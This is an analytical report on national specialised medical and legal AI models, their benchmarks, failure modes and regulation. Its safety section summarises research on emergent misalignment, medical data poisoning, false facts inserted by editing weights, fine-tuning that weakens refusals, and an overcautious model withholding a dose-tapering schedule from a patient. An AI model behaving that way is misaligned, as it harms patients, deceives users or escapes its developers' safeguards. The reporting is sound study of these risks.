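Lunit, a Seoul company that sells software for reading mammograms and chest X-rays, announced on 31 October 2025 that it would lead the medical part of the first project. Asia Business Daily's *Lunit Selected as Lead Institution for Government AI Strategic Project* describes a 23-member consortium of eight companies, six university research teams and nine medical institutions. The project is worth 18.2 billion won (about $13.5 million), of which 17.4 billion is the use of government GPUs. That leaves about 0.8 billion won ($600,000) for everything else. The members presumably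 pay their own staff, but the budget leaves little money for the specialists' time that worked cases and rubrics require.

Trillion Labs, a Korean start-up, trained the consortium's base model from scratch on about 5.5 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on science and medicine, according to the company's *Gravity-16B-A3B-Base*. Lunit then post-trained it into L1, a medical mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

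A model of that size takes relatively little computing power to train from scratch. By the same rule of thumb as for Kimi K2, pretraining took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The government lent the consortium 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip managed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, pretraining would have taken about five days. Small mixtures of experts usually train less efficiently, but even at a quarter of that speed it would have taken under three weeks. The consortium had the chips for about ten months, so most of the computing time was available for experiments, post-training and a larger successor.

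#### How good L1 is

The science ministry reviewed the project in spring 2026. Digital Today reports that the consortium scored above 80 points and needed 70 to continue. L1 did well against much larger general-purpose models at answering questions about medical papers, matching claims to evidence, and writing scientific code. The only one of these models that Digital Today names is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Lunit told investors that L1 had "significantly outperformed leading global large language models" (Lunit (2026)), but a comparison with such an old model can't support that claim.

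*L1-16B-A3B*, the documentation Lunit released with the model's weights, gives a more useful comparison with open-weight models. Lunit ran the tests itself but published the testing software, so others can repeat them.

| Model | Weighted average, 15 medical tests | MedQA | MedXpertQA, reasoning questions | HealthBench, consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 79.4 | 91.1 | 35.6 | 90.6 |
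| L1 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 27.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 75.3 | 81.8 | 45.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 75.1 | 87.8 | 35.9 | 92.2 |
| MedGemma 27B (Google) | 74.0 | 84.4 | 19.1 | 90.7 |

L1 beats MedGemma 27B on all four measures, which is impressive for a small model from a project that was about five months old. But GPT-OSS-120B, a free general-purpose model from OpenAI, has a higher average, and Gemma 4 does far better on the difficult specialist questions. The table contains no frontier models. L1's small size would be a good reason for a hospital with limited hardware to choose it, although GPT-OSS-120B also fits on a single large chip. L1 can take in only about 33,000 tokens at once, which might not be enough for the records of a patient with a long history.

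#### The hospital trials

In February and March 2026, the consortium tested a decision-support tool based on the model at Ilsan Hospital, which belongs to South Korea's public health insurer. Digital Today reports high accuracy at sorting emergency patients into five levels of urgency, and a 94.0% match on diagnosis names. The match rate measures agreement with the hospital's records, but doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right or whether the tool helped anybody reach it. It also depends on what information the model had, since matching a diagnosis is much easier with the doctor's full notes than with what a triage nurse knows when the patient arrives.

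The second phase, due to end in September 2026, was meant to double the model's size to as many as 32 billion weights and test it at nine hospitals in July and August. A preliminary version, L2-preview, was ready by 21 August, when Lunit held a two-day hackathon at which about 70 developers, students and clinicians used it to build medical question-answering systems and health chatbots (Kim (2026), in *Lunit Inc. Successfully Holds First Hackathon for Healthcare-Specific AI Models*). OpenAI supplied ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for the event, although the project was meant to give the country a model of its own.

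On 23 October, the Lunit executive Yoo Dong-geun presented hospital results at a medical AI conference in Seoul. *암 진료계획도 AI가 평가한다···루닛, 병원 실증서 가능성 확인* (안, 2026) reports that in a trial covering head and neck cancers and urological cancers, evaluators found the model's treatment and testing plans appropriate in 86.2% of cases. The model sometimes left out further tests that patients needed. About one plan in seven fell short, so a doctor would have to check them all.

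The model was also 92% accurate at detecting whether a diagnosis code was missing from an insurance claim. That figure means little unless we know what share of the claims lacked a code. If 8% did, a program that always answered "nothing missing" would also be 92% accurate. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a score for the second phase, so the main evidence of what that phase achieved is the developer's own presentation.

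In the project's other half, a consortium led by the university KAIST built K-Fold, a model with 2 billion weights that predicts the three-dimensional structure of protein complexes. The ministry found its accuracy close to that of Google's AlphaFold 3, and it took under a minute per prediction instead of about 30 minutes. This result is easier to interpret because K-Fold performs a single task and researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in a laboratory.

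### South Korea's general-purpose models

The larger programme is a knockout competition to build general-purpose models without using foreign weights. Five teams entered the first round, and the ministry eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains that Naver had used open-source components for processing video and audio without retraining them from scratch. This broke the competition's originality rules, although the components' licences allowed it.

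The ministry admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, for the second round and eliminated it on 18 August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each remaining team gets 1,000 B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. The medical consortium had a quarter as many chips.

Motif's elimination is hard to reconcile with the programme's goal of reaching 95% of frontier performance. Its model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index of capability, the highest of the four. The leading Claude model scored 63, and the ministry calculated that a Korean model needed more than 57 to meet the goal. Motif lost because the ministry also counted the opinions of experts and users, who preferred the others. A government that wants people to use its models has good reason to consider their opinions,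 but the competition then won't necessarily select the most capable model.

The scores also depended heavily on the choice of test. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 points (87%) on a Korean government agency's tests, but 9.48 out of 25 (38%) on the part based on Artificial Analysis' index. A minister who saw only the Korean tests would get a much more favourable picture of the models.

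The ministry has since discussed concentrating its money on one large model. The frontier project planned for 2027 would cost 4.7 trillion won, far more than any project so far and about 260 times as much as the medical project.

The competition has at least produced base models that hospitals could build on. 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, compares them:

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Commercial use |
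|---|---|---|---|
| LG K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | Allowed |
| SK Telecom A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | Allowed |
| Motif 3 Beta | 314 billion | 13 billion | Only with written permission |
| Upstage Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Allowed, if derived models carry the Solar name |

*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends a similar arrangement, in which the state backs general open models and companies specialise them. But the two Korean programmes ran in parallel. The medical consortium started work in November 2025, months before these versions came out, and trained its own much smaller base model. Nobody has yet shown whether a medical version of K-EXAONE 2.0 would beat L1 by enough to justify the extra hardware.

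### KMed.ai

Naver had more success with Seoul National University Hospital, with which it launched KMed.ai, a Korean-language medical model, on 28 November 2025. Digital Today reports that the training material included the hospital's clinical questions and answers, Korean medical law, and guidelines from hospital departments. Doctors can use KMed.ai to write notes, find evidence and work through complicated cases.

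Seoul National University's *How AI Is Transforming Medicine at SNUH* (2026) reports that KMed.ai averaged 96.4 on mock Korean medical licensing exams, which it describes as the highest score by any AI system. A frontier model might do about as well, since leading general models already score close to the maximum on the American equivalent. The article doesn't report how many doctors use KMed.ai, what it cost or how their work has changed. The model isn't a rebranded foreign one, according to the article, but the account of its origins is vague. The hospital built a first version, and a later one used Naver's technology.

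The hospital has also released two models for anyone to download. One drafts reports on chest X-rays and compares the X-rays with the patient's earlier images. The other, hari-q2.5-thinking, suggests what might be wrong with a patient and what to investigate next, and scored 89% on the mock exam. Judging by the "q2.5" in its name, it was probably built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If so, one of the country's leading hospitals has used both a domestic and a Chinese base model.

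### Switzerland

Switzerland began with a public general-purpose model, Apertus. The country's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. Training it took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual formula, roughly 60 times as many as L1's base. The training ran on Alps, a public supercomputer, so there is no commercial bill to compare with Korea's.

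Apertus is unusual because its developers published the training data and methods along with the weights, and excluded data from websites whose owners had objected to AI training. These choices make the model easier for a hospital's lawyers to approve. The exclusions also left less data to train on, and Apertus never performed close to the best general models of its time.

EPFL released its first medical model, Meditron, in 2023, before Apertus existed. It built Meditron by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines. Its newer MeditronFO is a method for making a medical version of any open model, so EPFL can use it again when a better one appears. EPFL's researchers have applied it to Apertus, the European EuroLLM and the American OLMo, according to IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs*. Switzerland has therefore added medical training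 to a national base model, which Korea has not yet done.

The laboratory behind it, LiGHT, says its version of Apertus is the best fully open medical model. That comparison excludes most of the strongest open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data secret. Use seems modest so far. The laboratory's download page showed 187 recent downloads of the EuroLLM version, though a single download could serve a whole hospital and most are probably never put to use. A hospital would next want a trial with doctors, like the one in Nairobi.

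### Singapore

GPT-Legal is the clearest example of a national legal model. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed it with the Singapore Academy of Law, a public body that runs LawNet, the country's main legal research service. The first version, announced in 2024, summarised judgments that human editors had not summarised, and the academy later added a tool that answers legal questions.

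Singapore avoided two problems that are common elsewhere, which are getting legal data and reaching users. The academy already had the judgments and a large body of editorial work, so it didn't need to fight a publisher like Thomson Reuters for them. Lawyers already used LawNet to find judgments, and would see the new summaries beside them without having to buy or learn another product. A country whose legal database belongs to a private company would have to negotiate for both the data and access to users.

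The public descriptions of GPT-Legal don't appear to include the base model, the cost or any independent test of accuracy, so it is impossible to tell whether the specialised training made it any better than an ordinary model with access to LawNet. Singapore hasn't relied on GPT-Legal alone. Its courts worked with the American company Harvey on tools for people who bring small claims without a lawyer.

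### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has spent heavily on general models. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was among the largest open-weight models. M42, an Abu Dhabi healthcare group that runs hospitals, built the first version of its medical model, Med42, on Llama 2 in 2023 and the second on Llama 3 in 2024. M42 could have chosen a domestic base, so its choice suggests that developers will pick whichever open model works best, even if their government has funded a different one.

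*Med42-v2* (Christophe et al., 2024) reported that the largest version of M42's model scored about 79% on MedQA, roughly level with GPT-4. An exam score doesn't show how it would perform in M42's own hospitals, and the company cautioned at the time that the model wasn't ready for clinical use. M42 did not publish the model's total cost.

### Who has customers?

The clearest commercial success in the Korean project has come from the older products of its leader, Lunit. Son (2026) reports in *Lunit Inc. Reports First-Half Revenue of 45.8 Billion Won, a “Record High* that the company took in 45.8 billion won ($34 million) in the first half of 2026, 23% more than a year before. The money came from cancer screening and software that helps drug companies analyse tissue samples. Lunit still makes a loss, and some of its sales come from Volpara, a New Zealand company it bought in 2024. But hospitals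 evidently want these products. By Lunit's count, its breast-screening software supports about a million mammograms a year in the Americas. 이 (2026) reports in *유럽 암검진부터 중국 병원까지…K의료AI, 해외 영토 확장* that Lunit will supply the whole breast-screening programme of Stockholm county.

These products succeed largely because they work across countries, whereas the usual case for national models is their knowledge of local conditions. A tumour looks much the same on a Korean and a Swedish mammogram, so Lunit can sell one product in many countries. About 95% of its revenue comes from abroad, and it earned only 2.4 billion won at home in six months. A company that depended on its knowledge of Korean guidelines would have been limited to that much smaller home market.

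L1 has no comparable sales. Lunit signed memoranda of understanding with Ilsan and Severance hospitals in May 2026, but these don't commit either hospital to pay. The model is also free to download, so Lunit would have to earn money from tools and support. It may still do that, since L1 was only a few months old and hospitals can take longer than that to approve new software.

In law, the best-known success from a mid-sized economy is Legora, a Stockholm company founded in 2023. Its software searches documents, compares contracts and drafts text for law firms, and runs largely on American models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By October 2025 the company had more than 400 customers in about 40 countries and a valuation of $1.8 billion, which rose to about $5.5 billion in March 2026.

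Legora didn't need Swedish judgments to sell software in London or New York. It can connect its tool to each country's legal sources and switch to a better model when one appears. But it depends on American suppliers. One of them, OpenAI, now sells to the same law firms, and another order like the one of June 2026 could cut off Legora's access to the best models it uses.

So far, the revenue has gone to companies selling single-task models or tools built on foreign models. Revenue alone is an unfair measure of public models, because governments give them away and want them partly as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Usage would be a better measure, but the Korean and Swiss projects mostly publish exam scores and pilot results. A funding ministry could require each hospital to report monthly how many clinicians opened the tool and how often they accepted its advice, which would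 cost very little compared with 256 GPUs.

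## How specialised models fail and whether they are safer

A tool that clinicians or lawyers use every day can do more good than one they ignore, but also more harm. Some of its likely failures are common to all language models, and good documents or extra training may reduce them. Others come from the specialised training itself or from the base model.

### False statements despite retrieval

A language model learns to produce probable text, so it often gives a confident answer even when it has no basis for one. Retrieval should help, but companies selling legal research tools in 2023 and 2024 advertised it as a complete solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

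*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested one legal AI tool from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions about American law. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, counting both false statements and false claims that a source supported a statement. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Many of the errors were misreadings of real law. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and supported this by citing the later case that had overturned it. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which a state court has no power to do. A search based on similarity can confuse an overturned case with the one that overturned it, or old housing law with new.

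Those tools are now two years old, but the problem has persisted. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested combinations of two search methods and four language models on the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or false claim. GPT-5 with a keyword search had the lowest rates and systems using a small Llama 3 model had the highest, so retrieval evidently doesn't make up for a weak base model.

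Long answers make matters worse. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, of which only 1.5% were unsupported or false. If such claims occurred at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − 0.985<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.24

The measured share was 20%. A housing adviser who wants fewer errors to look for could start by asking for a shorter answer.

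Better preparation of the documents also helps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each section of a statute before a language model reads it. Many of STARA's apparent mistakes were laws that government lawyers had missed, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. The researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. A justice ministry could prepare its own statutes like this without training a model.

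Models also tend to answer when the right source is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave models passages from American judgments and asked which of several listed rulings each passage cited. In 1,670 cases the right ruling wasn't on the list, and the models could answer "none of these". Six language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases. They were mostly cheap models with little or no reasoning switched on, so frontier models may do better.

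Wholly invented cases are rarer than they used to be, but the improvement has not been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models by having each write the same 92 legal documents. Fake citations fell from about 25% of all citations with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives lawyers more to check.

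Software can do some of this checking. With access to legal databases, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in court briefs, but only 53% of wrong page references. Its F1 score was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that checking that a case exists is not enough, because a real case may not support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

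Human researchers make mistakes too. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the 2025 comparison of legal research tools with ChatGPT, lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, while the AI products scored 74% to 78%.

### Advice that leaves something out

Medical advice can be accurate in every sentence and still harm a patient by omitting a test or a warning. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential harm from AI systems' advice in 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. Following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm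 in 37% of cases.

The grading software often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. A doctor reading the same advice might have inferred the action.

The four clinical tools tested in NOHARM, all of which use retrieval, beat the leading general models, which is one of the better results for specialised tools. Vishwanath and colleagues found that doctors preferred frontier models, but those doctors also rated clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. NOHARM measures whether the advice includes the right actions, not how clearly it is written. The clinical tools' lead may come more from the documents and instructions they are given than from changes to the model's weights.

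Some omissions result from safety training. Developers penalise models for giving the public dangerous instructions but may not penalise them for withholding something useful. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested this by presenting similar cases as questions from patients and from doctors. One patient had ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left, could not find a doctor to prescribe more, and knew that stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus declined to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it listed warning signs and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule but warned that ten days was too short.

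Across the models, important steps that conflicted with safety training appeared 13 percentage points less often in answers to patients than in answers to doctors. There was no significant difference for other steps. Gringras designed the scenarios to provoke this conflict, so the figures don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use.

The omissions were also easy for markers to miss. One AI marker, following a detailed protocol, found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but a second marker with a simpler rubric found no harm in 87% of them. A health service that trains its own model can decide how much the model tells patients, but its rubrics have to list what a good answer must contain as well as what it must avoid.

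### When professionals accept wrong answers

Hospitals and law firms usually respond to these problems by having a professional check the output. How well this works depends on the professional noticing the mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

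Citations strongly influenced these decisions. They make a tool easier to check, but they also make its remaining errors more persuasive. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the assistant's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Those numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder to begin with. Doctors also had reason to trust the sources, because the assistant was right 93% of the time when they appeared to support its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't.

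Wrong AI advice can also mislead pathologists when they estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it led experts to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Adding explanations to the AI's advice may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

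Doctors can also trust a tool too little. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those with AI did better, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own. Telling doctors to trust the tool more would therefore fix this problem but worsen over-reliance, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse.

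### What specialised training can break

#### Refusals

Developers train general models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. These refusals depend on the same weights that a hospital's engineers later adjust when they train the model on medical examples. Those examples may include thousands of helpful answers and no refusals, so the model can learn to comply with any request. The original safety training may also be shallow. Gringras points to research suggesting that it often changes how a model begins its answer more than how it reasons.

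Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from under 1% to about 16%. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers can limit this effect by adding examples of appropriate refusals to the training set. A ministry should still run the same refusal tests before and after specialised training, which costs very little.

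#### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the effect at about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1.

Training a model on bad medical or legal advice can also make it broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the incorrect health or legal answers, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd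 ones. When the team asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The team argues that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, they looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that had grown stronger after the bad training. One was associated with the speech of villains. Amplifying this pattern in the original model caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the damaged models made them misbehave less.

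Other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from zero to 40.7% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training on risky financial advice. Limiting the changes with LoRA does not prevent the effect, since Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 update.

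A careful developer is unlikely to train on data as bad as this. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. But the villain pattern was already stronger when only 5% were wrong, before ordinary tests detected any change. Marking errors could matter too, because the team also produced misalignment by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A developer that uses one cheap model to write its medical examples and another to mark them, with few doctors involved, takes a larger risk than one that pays specialists to check the examples and the marking.

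Training on about 120 examples of secure code then almost eliminated the misbehaviour in the model trained on insecure code. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which the misbehaviour disappeared from general tests after further harmless training but persisted on prompts resembling the original bad data. For a medical model, those prompts would be the questions doctors ask every day. Safety tests therefore need to include clinical questions as well as the standard ones about crime or world domination.

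#### False text and hidden flaws

Someone may also deliberately put false information into the training data. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with a widely used collection of web text. According to NYU Langone, where the research took place, corrupting 0.001% of the tokens significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that the corrupted models still did well on standard tests.

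A national project has some advantage here, because it can restrict its medical training to guidelines and papers that it has vetted. But its base model probably learned from the open web, and vetting the medical text doesn't remove what the model learned before. Alber and colleagues suggest comparing a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. This could catch a false claim about a drug before it reaches a doctor, wherever the model learned it.

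Tampering can also happen after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert chosen false facts without affecting its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that tested such a model with a medical exam would miss the change unless a question concerned one of those facts. Developers that publish their training data, such as the Swiss universities, let others search it for false text. That search wouldn't reveal later changes to the weights, so a hospital should also check that its copy matches the one the developer released.

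### Are specialised models a safer path than frontier development?

Supporters of specialised models can argue for them on grounds of safety as well as cost. Frontier developers try to improve their models at nearly everything, including potentially very harmful skills such as hacking. A country that spends its money on mammogram classifiers doesn't add to those dangers, because a classifier can't write malicious code. It can still miss a tumour, but doctors can count its mistakes by following up the patients.

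Outputs can be easy to check even when a language model produces them. Demir also tested four decision models, a new type of system that is built on a language model but returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a ruling in 30% of the cases where none of those listed was right, and declined to choose in 26% of the cases that did have a right answer. A law firm can use the probabilities to decide how cautious to be. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations, and the firm could send the disputed answers to a lawyer.

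The claim that specialising reduces pressure to race for more powerful AI is weaker. Building a national medical model removes a country from the race only if it would otherwise have entered, and few mid-sized economies would. Denmark's choice to specialise in medicine gives American and Chinese companies little reason to slow down. A government can also build specialised models while pursuing frontier AI, as South Korea plans to.

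The safety case also depends on what "specialised" means. A system has a narrow ability if it can do little outside its task, whoever controls it. It has a narrow use if it could do many tasks but its operators confine it to one. People who call specialised models safe often have narrow ability in mind, but many of the products have only a narrow use.

| System | Intended use | What it could do without restrictions | What confines it |
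|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | Estimating the chance of pneumonia | Little else | Its own limited ability |
| Decision model | Choosing among listed rulings | Choose among options on many subjects | The form of its output |
| Penda's AI Consult | Warning clinicians about possible errors | Anything GPT-4o can do | Penda's software |
| Harvey's Tenet | Legal work on a client's files | Probably most of what Kimi K3 can do | Harvey's harness |

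Developers of models like Tenet try to preserve general abilities, and some of what legal training adds is also useful outside law. For example, Harvey's due diligence model learned to delegate, which would help with almost any large task. Specialising a model as large as Tenet may therefore slightly increase some of the capabilities that worry people about frontier AI.

AI Consult shows that a hospital can limit AI to a narrow use without a specialised model. The restrictions came from Penda's software, and a hospital could put the same ones around a frontier model. However, they work only when the model is used through that software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight medical model can run it without them.

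The software's permissions matter most for agents, which act on files and systems as well as answering questions. For example, a housing adviser's agent might be able to read one tenant's folder and draft a letter. If it misunderstands a notice, or a document in the folder misleads it, the adviser can still catch the mistake before sending anything. If the agent can also open other tenants' folders, send emails and file court papers, the same mistake could disclose private information or cause a missed deadline before anyone checks. Training the model on legal material might make the mistake less likely, but it wouldn't limit the damage if the mistake happened.

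National developers may also have less to spend on safety than frontier companies. South Korea's medical project had little public money beyond its use of government chips. That money would not pay for much testing of refusals, hidden flaws and clinical advice in addition to the project's other work. A government can avoid many of these risks by choosing systems that do only a narrow task, such as a classifier that flags undated eviction notices, but a person still has to advise the tenant.

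## How health regulators and hospitals decide whether to trust AI

Few hospitals could find all of these faults on their own before buying a tool, so they rely on both their own checks and a regulator, which decides whether a company may sell the tool. Suppose a hospital wants a tool for its emergency department. A nurse records that a patient is breathless and has chest pain. A language model uses the nurse's notes to list likely diagnoses, such as pneumonia, heart failure or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung, which can kill quickly). A doctor sees the list and decides what to do. Before using the tool routinely, the hospital needs assurance, meaning evidence and procedures that justify relying on it for this purpose.

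### When software counts as a medical device

The developer of an AI tool first states the tool's intended purpose, including what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. In the UK, software with a medical purpose is a medical device, regulated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that the intended purpose also determines the device's risk class and the evidence its developer needs. In the AI Airlock, the regulator and developers try out the rules on real products.

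Software that suggests diagnoses clearly has a medical purpose. But under current British rules, software isn't a medical device if it only transcribes a consultation, summarises it, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review, according to recent MHRA guidance reported in the health technology site HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

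Medical device rules usually don't cover a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis. A doctor could still paste a nurse's notes into one and get the same list of diagnoses as from a regulated tool, perhaps from the same underlying model. The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't require those developers to show that the diagnoses are right. The developer of a national medical model sold for diagnosis therefore has costs that the developer of a competing chatbot avoids. Regulators can't easily close this gap, because if every model that can answer a medical question counted as a device, nearly all language models would need their approval.

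Products can also drift across the boundary. TORTUS, a tool that writes up consultations, produced content outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. Disclaimers did not prevent this. An Airlock workshop examined a chatbot from Numan, a weight-loss service, that combined blood test results, a memory of earlier conversations and personalised advice. Each feature seemed low-risk alone, but participants saw the combination as a medical device instead of a wellness product.

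### Risk classes and clinical evidence

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, from lowest to highest risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The emergency tool would probably be class IIb or III. Its maker would need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices.

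Great Britain still uses rules based on an older EU directive. Under these rules, diagnostic software is generally in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" and often in class I if it doesn't. Makers of most class I devices simply declare that their products comply. It isn't clear whether a list of possible diagnoses counts as direct diagnosis. The MHRA gives the example of a blood test. Telling someone they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia sounds more like a diagnosis than reporting a low haemoglobin level, but either could change what the person does next.

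The same tool might therefore need one of the strictest assessments in the EU and no outside assessment in Great Britain. Draft British regulations published in May 2026 would update the classes and could move some products into a higher class, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*.

European guidance asks makers of medical software for three kinds of clinical evidence. The emergency tool's makers would have to show that the information it uses is medically relevant to the diagnoses it lists, that the software processes this information correctly, and that the lists are accurate enough to be useful for the intended patients. This doesn't always require a randomised trial, but a trial would be the most convincing evidence for a tool that influences doctors' decisions.

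Makers can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device instead. The British draft would require them to show technical, biological and clinical equivalence, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. This could be difficult for language models, because two tools built on the same base model may behave quite differently if their instructions or documents differ.

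### Approving a product that varies and changes

Medical device rules were designed mainly for products that behave the same way every time. A language model can give different lists of possible diagnoses for identical notes, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. Suppose it leaves out pulmonary embolism in 10% of runs on one patient's notes. An assessor who ran the case once would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the list may still change if another nurse words the notes differently.

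The model may also change after approval. If the tool uses a closed model, the model's developer can retire the approved version, and some changes in the model are hard to trace to a particular update. With an open-weight model, a hospital can keep running the exact version the assessors examined, which is a good practical reason to run one locally.

A predetermined change control plan lets assessors agree to some updates in advance. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and how it will undo a change that goes wrong. NHS England developed such a plan in the Airlock for Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The plan covers changes to the tool's instructions, reference data, base model and monitoring. A person has to sign off each change, and it can't go ahead if, for example, the new version invents or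 leaves out too much.

The size of a technical change doesn't determine how much scrutiny it needs. Replacing a base model with the next one in the same family may be minor, while moving to one that reasons differently may be major. Removing the step where a doctor confirms the result doesn't change the model, but it could make the product much more dangerous.

Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* describes the draft British provisions for these plans. The provisions would apply only to products that an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, has assessed. Makers of class I products couldn't use the plans, though nobody outside the company routinely assesses updates to those products.

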